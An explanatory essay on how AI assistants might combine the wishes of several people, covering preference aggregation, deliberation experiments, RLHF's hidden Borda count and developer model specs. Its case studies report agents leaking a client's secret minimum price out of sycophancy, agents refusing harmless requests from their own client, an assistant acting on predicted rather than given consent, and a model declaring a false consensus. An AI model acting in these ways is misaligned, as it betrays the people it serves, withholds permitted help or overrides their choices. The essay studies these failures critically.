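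When people disagree about what is true, it is harder to stop the order of combining and updating their views from affecting the result. Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, imagines someone who consults two experts about a disease. Alice gives a 90% chance to no outbreak and 10% to a mild one, while Bob is certain of a severe one. Both then learn that there is an outbreak, but not how bad it is. Alice is now sure it is mild and Bob is still sure it is severe, so averaging their new beliefs gives each possibility 50%. Averaging their old beliefs and then updating on the news gives a mild outbreak only 9%, because Alice had thought any outbreak unlikely and so loses influence.

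Yang proves that if a rule gives the same result in any order, and follows the experts whenever they all prefer one option or all become more optimistic about one, it must copy a single expert and ignore the rest. Economists have a rule that avoids the problem of order by multiplying people's probabilities instead of averaging them, but it breaks one of Yang's other conditions. It also gives no answer for Alice and Bob, because every possibility had been ruled out by one or the other.

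In both procedures so far, Ann and Ben never interact. Yudkowsky's phrase "had grown up farther together" adds a third, in which the AI extrapolates people in each other's company. He doesn't want the AI to work out who someone would become by making every decision "alone in a padded cell". People influence each other, so leaving that out would make the prediction less accurate, and some of the influence makes them nicer. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can predict social life in detail, but thinks the same is true of a single person's volition. The AI would use whatever it could predict and treat the rest as spread.

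### A visit to Ben's father

Suppose Ben's father lives in the mountains and is getting old. Ben would love to spend the week with him but assumes Ann would be bored. Ann is fond of the old man but assumes Ben goes on holiday to get away from his family. Neither would enjoy making the other go, so neither has seriously considered a visit. If they talked, they would discover they both want to go.

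| Trip | Ann, extrapolated alone | Ben, extrapolated alone | Ann, after talking | Ben, after talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 9 | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| Mountains | 2 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| City | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Lake | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Mountains now beats Lake by 19 to 16 when the scores are added, by 90 to 64 when they are multiplied, and by 9 to 8 when only the less happy person's score counts. It is Ben's favourite and ties with Coast as Ann's, so the assistant no longer needs a compromise. Ann's 9 comes from her own pleasure in the company, so the assistant isn't counting Ben's enjoyment of the week twice.

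To find this, the assistant has to let both people's wishes change at once. Extrapolating Ann alone would not be enough, even if she were given facts such as Ben's feelings about his father, because whether she wants the visit depends on whether Ben would want it, and that depends on whether she would. If the assistant tells each of them only what the other wants at present, they learn that nobody is asking for a visit, and their scores for Mountains stay at 2 and 9.

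If the assistant books on a guess about how the talk would go, Ann bears most of the risk. Let *p* be the chance that they would both come to want the visit. Mountains then has an expected total of 19*p* + 11(1 − *p*), which beats Lake's 16 if *p* is above 0.625. Ann's own expected score is 9*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which beats her 8 at the lake only if *p* is above about 0.86. A sensible assistant would mention the father, let them talk, and find out whether he wants visitors.

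### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Talking can undo an agreement as well as create one. Suppose a friend offers Ann and Ben a venture that depends on next summer's weather. If the summer is dry, Ann gains 10 points and Ben loses 10. If it is wet, the reverse happens. Ann is 80% sure of a dry summer and Ben is 80% sure of a wet one, so each expects to gain 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, and both say yes. But if talking led them to the same probability *p* of a dry summer, Ann would expect 20*p* − 10 and Ben would expect 10 − 20*p*. These add up to zero whatever *p* is, so Ann and Ben could not both expect to gain.

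The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin gave the name "spurious unanimity" to agreement that rests on conflicting reasons. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015), which he wrote in 1997, describes a poor, traditional country whose people are deciding whether they want a bridge to a fast-modernising neighbour. An international organisation will pay for it if they agree. Some of them expect a large influx of foreign goods and people, and hope it will end a way of life they consider backward. The others treasure that way of life, and expect the bridge to add a little convenience without threatening it. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin thinks their agreement gives the organisation no reason to build it. He argues that a bare preference isn't a reason, so the organisation has to look at why people want the bridge, and their reasons conflict.

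People can agree on a voting rule in the same way. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment both back a two-thirds threshold, because each side believes more than two thirds of voters share its view.

Such cases are common. Mongin shows that, in the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, two people who hold different beliefs and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways will agree on infinitely many gambles for opposite reasons. A helper that looked for anything both would accept could therefore always find another such bet. According to *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), spurious unanimity can arise even between people who consider the same set of beliefs reasonable. If Ann and Ben both thought the chance of a dry summer could be anything from 20% to 80%, and each optimistically picked the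 end of the range that suited them, each would again expect to gain 6.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, offer a test that a helper could use. Everyone must prefer the deal given their own beliefs, and there must also be some single belief that would make them all prefer it if they shared it. In one of their examples, Agnes asks Barry's fund to put $1 million into her start-up in return for half the profit, which will be $10 million if the company succeeds. She thinks it has a 90% chance and he thinks 30%, but even at his odds the fund's expected gain is 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million. The deal passes because both would still want it if he shared her optimism. It moves risk from Agnes, who can't bear it, to Barry's fund, which can. The weather venture, Ann and Ben's bet on the football match, and the robot's plan to divide the cake by colour all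 fail the test.

A mistake that everyone shares will pass this test. For example, Ann and Ben's early preference for City over Lake would pass, because they both based it on the belief that the weather would be fine.

People can also agree on something false because each has only part of the evidence. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball from an urn that contains few white balls and put it back, without seeing the other's draw. An observer then asks them whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Suppose that one ball in ten is white and that both people draw white. Each reasons that the other's ball was probably black, so both put the chance of an odd number at 90%, although the number is two. An observer who understood the set-up could infer from their agreement that both were wrong, and they would change their minds on hearing each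 other's answer.

*Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) discusses a similar problem with a three-horse race. Suppose Ann knows that horse 1 can't win, and Ben knows that horse 2 can't. Each thinks horse 3 has an even chance, so neither would rather bet on it than on the other two together. But what they know together implies that horse 3 will win. An assistant that extrapolated Ann's and Ben's wishes separately, without telling either what the other knew, could combine the results perfectly and still miss this.

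### Should the assistant sign them up?

Ann and Ben are adults who have both agreed to the weather venture, and it leaves nobody else worse off. Gilboa and colleagues also acknowledge a coherent view on which probabilities are no different from tastes, because both are just parts of a mathematical description of how someone chooses. On that view, a bet on the weather is as respectable as swapping an apple for a banana. They answer that people treat the two differently in practice. People might ask an expert how likely a dry summer is, but not whether they themselves like bananas. Two people can also swap fruit without either being mistaken, but at least one of Ann and Ben must be wrong about the odds.

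Some bets only move points between friends, but people will also make bets that cost money to settle. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2012), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, describe two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, who bet $100 on whether a pillow has a natural or an artificial filling. Each is 90% sure of being right. To find out, they have to cut open the pillow, which costs $50 to replace. In the paper's calculation, each expects to gain $35 on average, from a 90% chance of gaining $50 after the pillow is paid for and a 10% chance of losing $100. Whoever is right, the two of them together end up $50 poorer. Brunnermeier and colleagues would judge such deals by whether they are wasteful under every reasonable belief, which avoids having to decide whose belief is correct.

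What the assistant should do depends on which kind of volition it aims at. Ann and Ben currently want the venture, so an assistant that acts on joint volition could carry it out, preferably after pointing out that each is counting on the other to be wrong. It shouldn't look for more ventures of this kind. If Ann and Ben would lose interest after comparing evidence, the assistant couldn't describe the venture as their joint extrapolated volition.

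They might not lose interest, though. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start from the same beliefs, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal. But Ann and Ben may start from different beliefs, and then they could still disagree after each had heard everything the other knows, with no further facts for extrapolation to add.

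If a helper in that position wants to listen to both Ann and Ben, it should expect to turn down some things they both ask for. Mongin describes a theorem about an observer who has consistent beliefs and preferences and follows every unanimous preference. If people differ in both beliefs and tastes, this observer has to adopt one person's beliefs or one person's tastes, and under a stricter version of unanimity no such observer is possible. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves a new result of this kind. Even if the observer can treat people's beliefs more flexibly, it is still difficult to follow unanimous preferences without ignoring somebody.

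### Did they want it all along?

After their talk, Ann and Ben might say that they had always wanted to visit Ben's father, or that the idea came out of the talk. An assistant that tries to predict such talks needs to know which is true, because it can only find a want that already exists.

Preference synthesis is the search for something that people with conflicting preferences would all rather have than what they asked for. On one view, it finds an option that is new to them but reconciles wants they already had. Ann wanted good company, Ben wanted hills and his father, and the visit gives each of them what they wanted.

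On the other view, synthesis creates the want. Ann alone can have at most the beginnings of a want about what "we" should do, and it becomes a real want only when Ben joins in. Afterwards the visit will seem so obvious that both of them will remember it as a discovery, but that doesn't show that the want existed beforehand.

Both views of the visit are partly true. Ann was fond of Ben's father before anyone spoke. But her wish to go depended on Ben's and his depended on hers, so it would have been stable for both to want the visit or for neither to want it. The outcome depends on who speaks first, and nothing they wanted beforehand determines that. If Ben speaks first and says that he worries about his father, Ann warms to the idea. If Ann speaks first and says how badly she needs to get away from everybody, Ben never mentions the visit.

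The better persuader may also get their way. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* that in ordinary discussions people may not hear all voices equally, and that some take extreme positions to gain influence. If Ben wears Ann down, she may tell the assistant that Mountains is a 9 and then have a week that is worth 2 to her.

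Yudkowsky answers that people, under their extrapolated volition, may judge some social influences not worth extrapolating, so the AI needn't search out the most appealing trash television. But other people also shape a person's views about which influences are acceptable. Once Ben has worn Ann down, she may see nothing wrong with how he argued.

A helper that could simulate the conversation might run it many times, varying who speaks first and how hard each person pushes. If Ann and Ben choose Mountains in nearly every run, it makes little practical difference whether the conversation revealed a wish they already had or created a new one. If they choose it in half the runs, the chance is below both thresholds for booking Mountains on a guess, and the helper should let the real Ann and Ben decide.

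Joint reflection need not have special authority. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) define the will of humanity as the set of every individual's considered judgements about possible futures. They mention the argument that only the results of collective deliberation should count, but leave this requirement out of their definition. This avoids privileging the best talker, but Ann's and Ben's separate judgements would then have to be combined in some other way, and Konya and colleagues leave open how to do that.

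### What happens when people do talk

No one can observe the conversation that Ann and Ben would have after years of growing up together, but researchers have brought strangers together to consider political questions and measured their views before and after.

Tessler and colleagues built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. They named it after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people will reach agreement if they deliberate under ideal conditions. Small groups in Britain, usually of five, considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member wrote down an opinion in private. One language model drafted many possible group statements, another predicted how each member would rank them, and the system used a voting rule to choose among them. The members then rated the leading statements and wrote criticisms of the winner, and the system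 revised it.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in total. In one, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a trained human mediator who would earn a bonus for winning. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. In later groups, about two thirds of choices favoured the revised statement over the original. People might simply like whatever they see last, so Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment in which they gave the machine the criticisms in only some cases. People ranked the revisions higher when the machine had received the criticisms.

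Members' own positions also moved closer together after AI mediation, but not after they exchanged opinions directly. Support for the majority's position grew. The AI incorporated the minority's criticisms into its revisions, but outside judges saw no significant difference in whether its statements and the human mediators' included the minority's view.

In the mediated groups, people dealt privately with the machine and never spoke to each other. Nobody gained by speaking first or loudest, but the machine's choice of words had great influence. Tessler and colleagues concluded that bias in the AI did not explain the changes of view. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM commentary on the study, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. That seems right for Ann and Ben, who are going on holiday partly to spend time together. Another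 weakness is that the machine aims for endorsement, so it could succeed with a statement that people endorse for opposite reasons, as with the bridge.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, look for agreement in people's reasons. A chatbot interviewed 500 Americans about what an AI should consider when it answers three deliberately divisive questions, one of them from someone thinking about an abortion. The interviews replaced slogans with more specific aims, which can be compatible. For example, one adviser could both help the woman choose without imposing an agenda, which a person might want in place of "pro-choice", and help her find people with more life experience, which a person might want in place of following a religious leader.

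Participants then judged which of two such values was wiser in a given situation, and their judgements formed a network that Klingefjord and colleagues call a moral graph. About 89% felt well represented, and the same proportion thought the graph was fair even if their own value wasn't judged the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had identified these people as experts. This is a simple substitute for extrapolation, because people indicate which values they would regard as an improvement. But people can think a process is fair without coming to want what it recommends.

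Neither study shows how long such agreement lasts. The best evidence on that comes from America in One Room, a Deliberative Poll, in which a random sample of people answer a questionnaire, deliberate, and answer it again. In September 2019, 523 registered voters spent a long weekend in Dallas reading balanced briefing papers, talking in groups of about 13 and questioning experts who disagreed with each other. A control group of 844 answered the same questions at home. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues report in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024) that Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on 20 of the 26 proposals that had divided them most sharply, while the control group hardly changed. Some shifts were as large as 40 percentage points, among Republicans on the harshest immigration measures and among Democrats on the most ambitious redistribution.

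Fishkin and colleagues turned the answers to those 26 proposals into scores from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The participants' averages were:

| Issue | Before | After the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |

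Ten months later, about 70% of the shift on immigration had disappeared, as had more than 80% of the shifts on foreign policy and the economy. Views on health did not revert, but after Fishkin and colleagues adjusted for changes in the control group, there seemed to be no lasting effects on policy views. A year after the weekend, however, participants still differed from the control group in how they intended to vote and how they did vote, which Fishkin and colleagues attribute to greater political engagement. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, the same researchers turn to automated deliberation as a way to reach far more people.

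They don't think the return to earlier views undermines the method, because its purpose is to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh. The return is more awkward for joint extrapolation, since an AI would have to decide whether to act on what people wanted on Sunday afternoon or what they wanted the following July. By July the participants had gone back to their usual company and news, in the middle of a bitter election campaign. They may have forgotten what they learned, or the influence of a pleasant weekend with strangers may have worn off.

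The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of talking from the effect of learning. Participants had briefing papers, experts and each other, and the control group had none of these. Some of the change might have happened if everyone had read the papers alone, which would be closer to extrapolating people separately and then combining the results.

Ann and Ben's assistant can check more directly than any of these researchers could. After the couple have talked about Ben's father, it can wait a few days, ask each of them privately whether they still want to go to the mountains, and only then pay the deposit.

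## What goes wrong when a helper takes one target for another?

An assistant can know exactly what Ann wants and still book the wrong holiday, if its job was to find out what she and Ben want together. Mistakes like this are easy to miss because someone wants, or would want, what the assistant did. They also tend to hurt the same people, such as whoever wasn't in the conversation or whoever gave way last time.

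### One person speaks for two

Ann's sister invites the couple to dinner on Saturday, and Ann tells her assistant to say they'd love to come. The assistant accepts for both of them. Ben is singing in a concert that night and doesn't hear about the dinner until Friday. Ann believed what she said, because she wanted them both to go and assumed Ben was free. The assistant's mistake was to treat her wish about the two of them as a wish they shared.

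This error can grow over time. When the assistant gets Ann wrong, she corrects it, so its information about her improves. Ben never writes to it, so it keeps relying on what Ann first said about him, and its mistakes mostly affect him. The assistant can catch the error by checking whether everything it knows about what "they" want came from Ann, in which case it doesn't yet know what they want.

Bringing Ben into the conversation helps, but the assistant then has to tell two people apart. OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) announced a feature that let friends, family or colleagues share one conversation with the assistant, for instance to organise a dinner. The company's *Model Spec* tells the assistant to ignore an instruction once a later message with the same authority contradicts it. That makes sense when one person changes their mind. But suppose Ann and Ben both have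 the ordinary authority of a user, and she asks for the coast before he asks for the mountains. If the assistant applied the rule literally, Ben would get his choice because he wrote last. OpenAI has since begun to close the feature, and *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* says nobody could start a new group chat from July 9, 2026.

Yang and colleagues tested models on scheduling meetings as well as on conflicting orders. Simulated colleagues told the assistant when they were free, and it had to find a time that suited everyone who needed to attend. The best of the 26 models, GLM-5.3, succeeded 80% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded just under 70% of the time. GLM-5.3's success rate was 85% when the colleagues disclosed all their constraints at the start and 75% when they held some back. The much older Llama 3 70B, which succeeded in only 23% of cases, often settled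 on a time before it had asked everyone. In one conversation it declared a consensus although a participant had said they couldn't make it. Models succeeded less often with larger groups. Scheduling is still easier than planning a holiday, because the assistant only has to find a time that works and needn't weigh one person's enjoyment against another's boredom.

An assistant that asks Ben privately what he wants must also use his answer without revealing his secrets. Yang and colleagues tested something similar by having models guard confidential information, such as salaries, that only some users could see. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 out of 100 for protecting the information but only 60.4 for helping the people entitled to it. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 84.1 for helping, but its protection score fell from 99.7 in the first round of questions to 91.1 by the tenth. As a go-between, GPT-5.6 Sol might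 refuse to tell Ann which dates Ben had offered her, while Claude Sonnet 5 might eventually reveal why he doesn't want to stay with her sister.

### A concession becomes a preference

Suppose Ann and Ben choose a city for a trip together and enjoy it. The following spring Ann wants a week on her own, and the assistant suggests three more cities. But she would have chosen the coast the first time if Ben hadn't been coming. The assistant has mistaken what she would accept when travelling with Ben for what she likes.

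The mistake gets worse if the assistant uses the same record the next time it looks for a compromise. On a scale from 0 (a holiday spent entirely on a beach) to 100 (one spent entirely in the hills), suppose Ann's ideal is 0, Ben's is 100, and the assistant picks 50. It then records 50 as Ann's ideal but keeps Ben's at 100, because he also goes walking without her. The next compromise is 75, and the one after that is 87.5. The *n*th compromise is 100(1 − 1/2ⁿ), so the holidays get closer and closer to Ben's ideal even though the assistant splits the difference every time. If it instead records the compromise as both people's ideal, it will conclude that they agree, and may never again suggest a holiday spent entirely in either place.

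If Ann chooses cities only when Ben comes along, she may just want to avoid an argument. The assistant should therefore keep what she accepted separate from what she prefers, as the group-travel benchmark by Cheng and colleagues does. It should also record who was with her and what else she could have chosen.

### An agent gives away its client's position

An agent that acts for one person can make a related mistake within a single phone call by looking for an outcome that pleases both sides. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* gives the example of a woman selling a car. She is asking $15,000 but would accept $12,000, and she tells her agent to keep that minimum secret and to walk away below $11,500. The buyer asks for the lowest price she would take, and the agent tells him $12,000. He then offers $11,500 in cash, take it or leave it. The agent says that works and adds that the seller seems pretty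 motivated.

Every reply helped the person the agent was talking to. The paper traces this to sycophancy, a tendency to defer to the current speaker that models learn when developers train them on people's ratings. The seller hadn't asked the agent to find a fair compromise, though someone might call $11,500 one, since the buyer wanted it and she might put up with it. She can spot the problem if the agent's report explains at length why the buyer's offer was reasonable but says little about what the agent did to improve it.

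The paper tested 13 models on 36 scenarios, each with three different sets of instructions. Nine models failed their client in fewer than 20% of runs, and three failed in more than half. Those three leaked secrets in only 3% of runs, but in 67% they refused harmless requests from the client herself, such as summarising her own notes, as if she were the opponent. On a fresh set of scenarios, GPT-5, one of the three, failed 93% of the time. The nine better models became less reticent on the fresh scenarios, and their leaks rose from 12% of runs to 18%.

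A prompt with seven rules about loyalty kept the nine models' failures at 20% or below. But whenever this prompt or one of the paper's retraining methods reduced a model's leaks or refusals, it increased the other. Other language models did the judging, one of the two authors works at a company that sells phone agents of this kind, and GPT-5 has had several successors. Even so, the finding about refusals is a useful warning for anyone choosing an agent by how well it keeps secrets, since an agent that refuses everything would score highest.

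### The helper acts on agreement nobody has given

A man asks his assistant to order the usual groceries. He has often said that he would like to lose weight, so the assistant leaves out the biscuits. He would probably agree that this was wise if he thought about his health for a year, but he hasn't agreed to it, and he finds out only when he unpacks the bags.

The assistant predicted his answer when it could have asked him, then treated the prediction as permission. The prediction may have been wrong, since the biscuits could have been for his niece. Even if it was right, he lost the chance to decide for himself what to eat. Someone who would agree if asked hasn't yet agreed. The mistake with the lemonade in the earlier example is more forgivable, because the friend can see at once what happened and hand the lemonade back.

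This error is hard to correct because the person's objections stop counting as evidence. If the assistant claims that the man wants fewer biscuits now, he can refute it by saying that he doesn't, but if it claims that he would want fewer after a year of reflection, it can attribute any complaint to his not having reflected yet. An assistant that reasons this way will treat "no" as a sign that it needs to be more patient with him. A human helper who makes the same mistake tends to say "you'll thank me later", or to keep the other person from finding out until it is too late to object.

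With two people, the loss of consent is easier to overlook because an extrapolated compromise looks fair. An assistant that books the lake for Ann and Ben without explaining why has chosen the best trip in the table, but they scored that trip at 4 and 5. As far as they can tell, the assistant has ignored them both, and they may reasonably stop trusting it with holidays.

### Everyone agrees and everyone is wrong

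Five friends ask a shared assistant to plan a walk along the shore, and all five are happy with a path that the sea covers at high tide. They expect it to be dry because they all checked the same out-of-date tide table. The assistant sends them the route because they all agree.

Agreement is good evidence only if people could have made mistakes independently. If each friend had an independent 20% chance of being mistaken, the chance of all five being mistaken would be 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. Since they all read the same table, the chance is still 20%, the same as for one person. The assistant had a count of the people who agreed, but no information about how many had checked. Ann and Ben's vote for the city has the same weakness.

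A helper has probably made this mistake if it knows an unmentioned fact that would change most of their minds. It can correct the mistake without overriding anyone. The friends lose no freedom by learning when the tide comes in, whereas the man with the groceries had no say. Telling people the fact and then asking again avoids both errors, provided there is time and the helper isn't choosing its facts to manipulate them.

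People can also be content with a result because they don't know how it came about. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents spent a week buying and selling belongings for employees at the company's San Francisco office. The agents wrote the listings, haggled and closed the deals without checking with anyone. According to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*, 69 employees took part, and the agents made 186 deals totaling just over $4,000.

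Anthropic also wanted to know whether stronger agents would get better deals. It ran four versions of the market in parallel, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. In two of them, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. On average, sellers with Opus earned $2.68 more per item and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less, a noticeable difference when the average deal was worth a little over $21.

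The people with weaker agents didn't clearly notice. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal* reports that participants were broadly satisfied and that 46% would pay for a similar service. Anthropic didn't tell them which model had represented them until after the experiment. Their satisfaction shows that they accepted the deals as they understood them, but not whether they would have accepted a weaker negotiator if asked. Losses were small in trades over items like a bag of ping-pong balls, but the same agents could one day negotiate rents or salaries.

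### Treating a crowd of raters as one person

Developers of language models confuse one person with many on a much larger scale when they train on ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and say which is better. The developer fits a reward model, which gives every answer a single score, and then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. The usual method assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer *a* to answer *b* is

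exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b)))

where u(a) and u(b) are the two scores and exp is the exponential function. The bigger the gap between the scores, the more predictable the choice. This would be a reasonable description of one person with steady tastes who sometimes slips. In practice the comparisons come from many people who disagree, and the reward model never learns who made which choice.

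Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the scores in that case rank answers by their Borda count, provided raters compare every pair equally often and there is plenty of data. Borda count is a voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every other option they rank below it. The best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted number of wins match its actual number, and an answer's predicted wins go up with its score. Answers that win more comparisons overall therefore get higher scores, no matter which raters made the comparisons.

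Suppose 55 raters rank four answers in the order A, B, C, D, and another 45 rank them B, C, D, A.

| Answer | Points from the 55 | Points from the 45 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 165 | 0 | 165 |
| B | 110 | 135 | 245 |
| C | 55 | 90 | 145 |
| D | 0 | 45 | 45 |

B wins by 245 to 165, although 55 of the 100 raters like A best. The reward model's scores imply that a typical rater would choose B over A, but most of these raters would choose A. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call the person whose tastes match the scores a "mythical" user.

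B may well be the right answer to give these people. Nobody ranks it below second, while 45 of them rank A last, so B is easy to defend as an account of what the group wants together. But the developer didn't choose the Borda count and may not know about its peculiarities. Without answers C and D, A would have beaten B by 55 to 45. Whoever writes the answers can therefore change the winner by adding some that no rater would put first.

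Raters can also get their way by lying. If the 55 who like A pretended that their order was A, D, C, B, which puts the answer they like least second, A would win with 165 points, against 155 for D, 145 for C and 135 for B. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. Paid raters with no stake in the result may not bother, but users who rate answers to questions they care about might.

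Counting wins also ignores how much each person gains or loses. In another example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Suppose that 80 students in 100 each lose 1 point by reading about the grant and the other 20 each gain 30. Mentioning it then produces a net gain of 520 points. If the 20 gained only 2 points each, there would be a net loss of 40. But the students' ratings would be the same in both cases, 80 to 20 against mentioning the grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can work out the average benefit from comparisons like these.

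In real data, people who care more may choose more consistently, which gives the developer some information about the intensity of their preferences. Gölz and colleagues worked out how much this helps, using a measure called distortion. A training method's distortion is the highest average satisfaction it could have given users divided by the average it gives them, in the population where this ratio is largest. Satisfaction runs from 0 to 1, and a perfect method would have a distortion of 1. The parameter β measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. At β = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

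If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. For some groups of users, then, the best available answer would be about two and a half times as satisfying as what they get, however cleverly the developer uses their ratings.

RLHF can do considerably worse than this. When β is large, its distortion is at least about twice the minimum. Developers also usually keep the trained model close to the original one, and under that restriction the distortion can grow exponentially with β. If the two answers in a pair aren't drawn independently, it may have no limit. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, is equivalent to RLHF in this analysis, so it has the same problem. These results are worst cases over all imaginable populations, so they don't measure how much the users of any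 current model are losing.

Gölz and colleagues find that another method, Nash learning from human feedback, keeps distortion near the minimum with or without the restriction. It chooses an answer, or a random mixture of answers, that no alternative would beat in head-to-head comparisons. In the example with 100 raters, it would always give A, which beats each of the other answers by 55 to 45. The 45 raters who put A last might not consider this an improvement. A better worst-case guarantee of average satisfaction doesn't settle what a divided group wants together.

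Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that developers at least find out where raters disagree, by fitting a range of scores to each answer instead of a single score. They tried this on a public set of ratings in which half the comparisons were about which answer was more helpful and half were about which was less harmful. An ordinary reward model trained on all of them preferred a harmful answer to a safe one for 25% of the prompts designed to trick chatbots. A model that fitted ranges, and judged each answer by the bottom of its range, did so for 13%. It was only slightly less accurate at judging helpfulness, at 66% compared with 68% for the ordinary model. Using the bottom of the range gives extra influence to whoever dislikes an answer most. That works well for dangerous requests, but when people are choosing a holiday, it would let one fussy traveller rule out nearly every option.

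### What companies tell their assistants to do

Some of the rules that developers have written for assistants also address these mistakes directly. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several things that Anthropic's model Claude should pay attention to when somebody asks for help. The first is the person's immediate desires, "interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may like several, while someone who wants their essay to flow better probably doesn't want new arguments in it. Claude should also consider the person's deeper goals. A user who asks it to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out any other bugs it notices, though it needn't fix them.

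The list also includes the user's autonomy and wellbeing. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can object but should then try to do it their way. If the user mentions that their boss will fire them unless the code works, Claude might consider whether to mention the stress. This also involves extrapolation, because Claude may let people depend on it in ways they "would endorse on reflection". Most people who ask for code don't want a programming lesson, but someone who has said they want to improve might. In these examples, Claude's guess about what the person would want affects what it mentions or how it helps, but the person still makes the decision. The grocery assistant could have done the same by asking whether he still wanted the biscuits.

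Askell and colleagues also describe how Claude should treat people it isn't working for. In a negotiation, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side "without representing their interests". The agent selling the car couldn't lie to the buyer, but it would have no duty to get him a bargain. Ben's case is less clear, because Claude isn't working for him but he isn't Ann's opponent either. Claude should care about his wellbeing, which would probably rule out a week he would hate, but this is less than giving his wishes the same weight as Ann's.

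The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* puts more weight on limits agreed between the assistant and the user. If a user is having trouble with someone they know, the assistant can suggest what to say but must never contact that person on its own initiative. For longer tasks, the two must agree on what the assistant may do, what it may spend and when it must stop and ask. In one example, a user wants a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the assistant proposes a hotel near the meetings, a total budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours, and asks whether that sounds right. It must then stay within those limits even if exceeding them seems to be in the user's best interest.

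This rule bars helpers from acting on agreement nobody has given. The drawback is that an assistant that finds the perfect hotel for $4,050 while its user is asleep has to wait. OpenAI also recognises the opposite danger. If an assistant asks for approval too often, people get used to approving everything, and their consent then means little.

The *Model Spec* says the assistant should assume, unless there is evidence against it, that users have a weak preference for kindness, truth and the flourishing of humanity, though this can never override their instructions. The assistant should also consider what third parties might want when it interprets an instruction. Ben's wishes can therefore affect how it interprets "book us a week away", but not once Ann has said "the coast". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe later updates in December 2025 and August 2026, mainly about teenagers, false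 premises and clarity about what a model can do.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the *Model Spec*, and Askell and colleagues expect Claude to fall short of its constitution at times.

### Is it enough to obey the user?

A simpler policy would be for each assistant to aim only at its user's wishes and leave the protection of everyone else to the law. This has several advantages. The user can see what the assistant does and correct it, and it is clear who is responsible when something goes wrong. Nobody has to trust a software company's idea of the common good. People also settle many conflicts well when each side has a loyal representative, as in court. The *Model Spec* partly takes this approach, since it forbids the assistant to act as an enforcer of law or morality, or to try to benefit humanity directly unless somebody instructs it to.

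Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call an AI system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, whatever the effects on others, and socially aligned if it pursues society's broader goals, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. In one of their examples, Ted wants software that screens job applications without racial bias, so he leaves race out of the data. The software picks up the old bias from names, addresses and schools. This is a failure of direct alignment, because Ted didn't get what he wanted. Mark runs a social network and wants users to spend more time on it. His recommendation system achieves that but makes politics more polarised, and when he finds out he changes nothing. The system is directly aligned with Mark but not socially aligned.

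Ted's case shows that even an assistant with one target can't just obey. Ted told the software to leave out race, but he wanted fair hiring, and it would have served him better by warning him that leaving out race wouldn't make the hiring fair. Mark's case is harder for anyone who wants to rely on the law, because he may not have broken any. A system that understood his wishes better would only have made things worse. "Obey the user" also gives no guidance when there is more than one user, so a couple or an office team would still need a way to decide what they want together.

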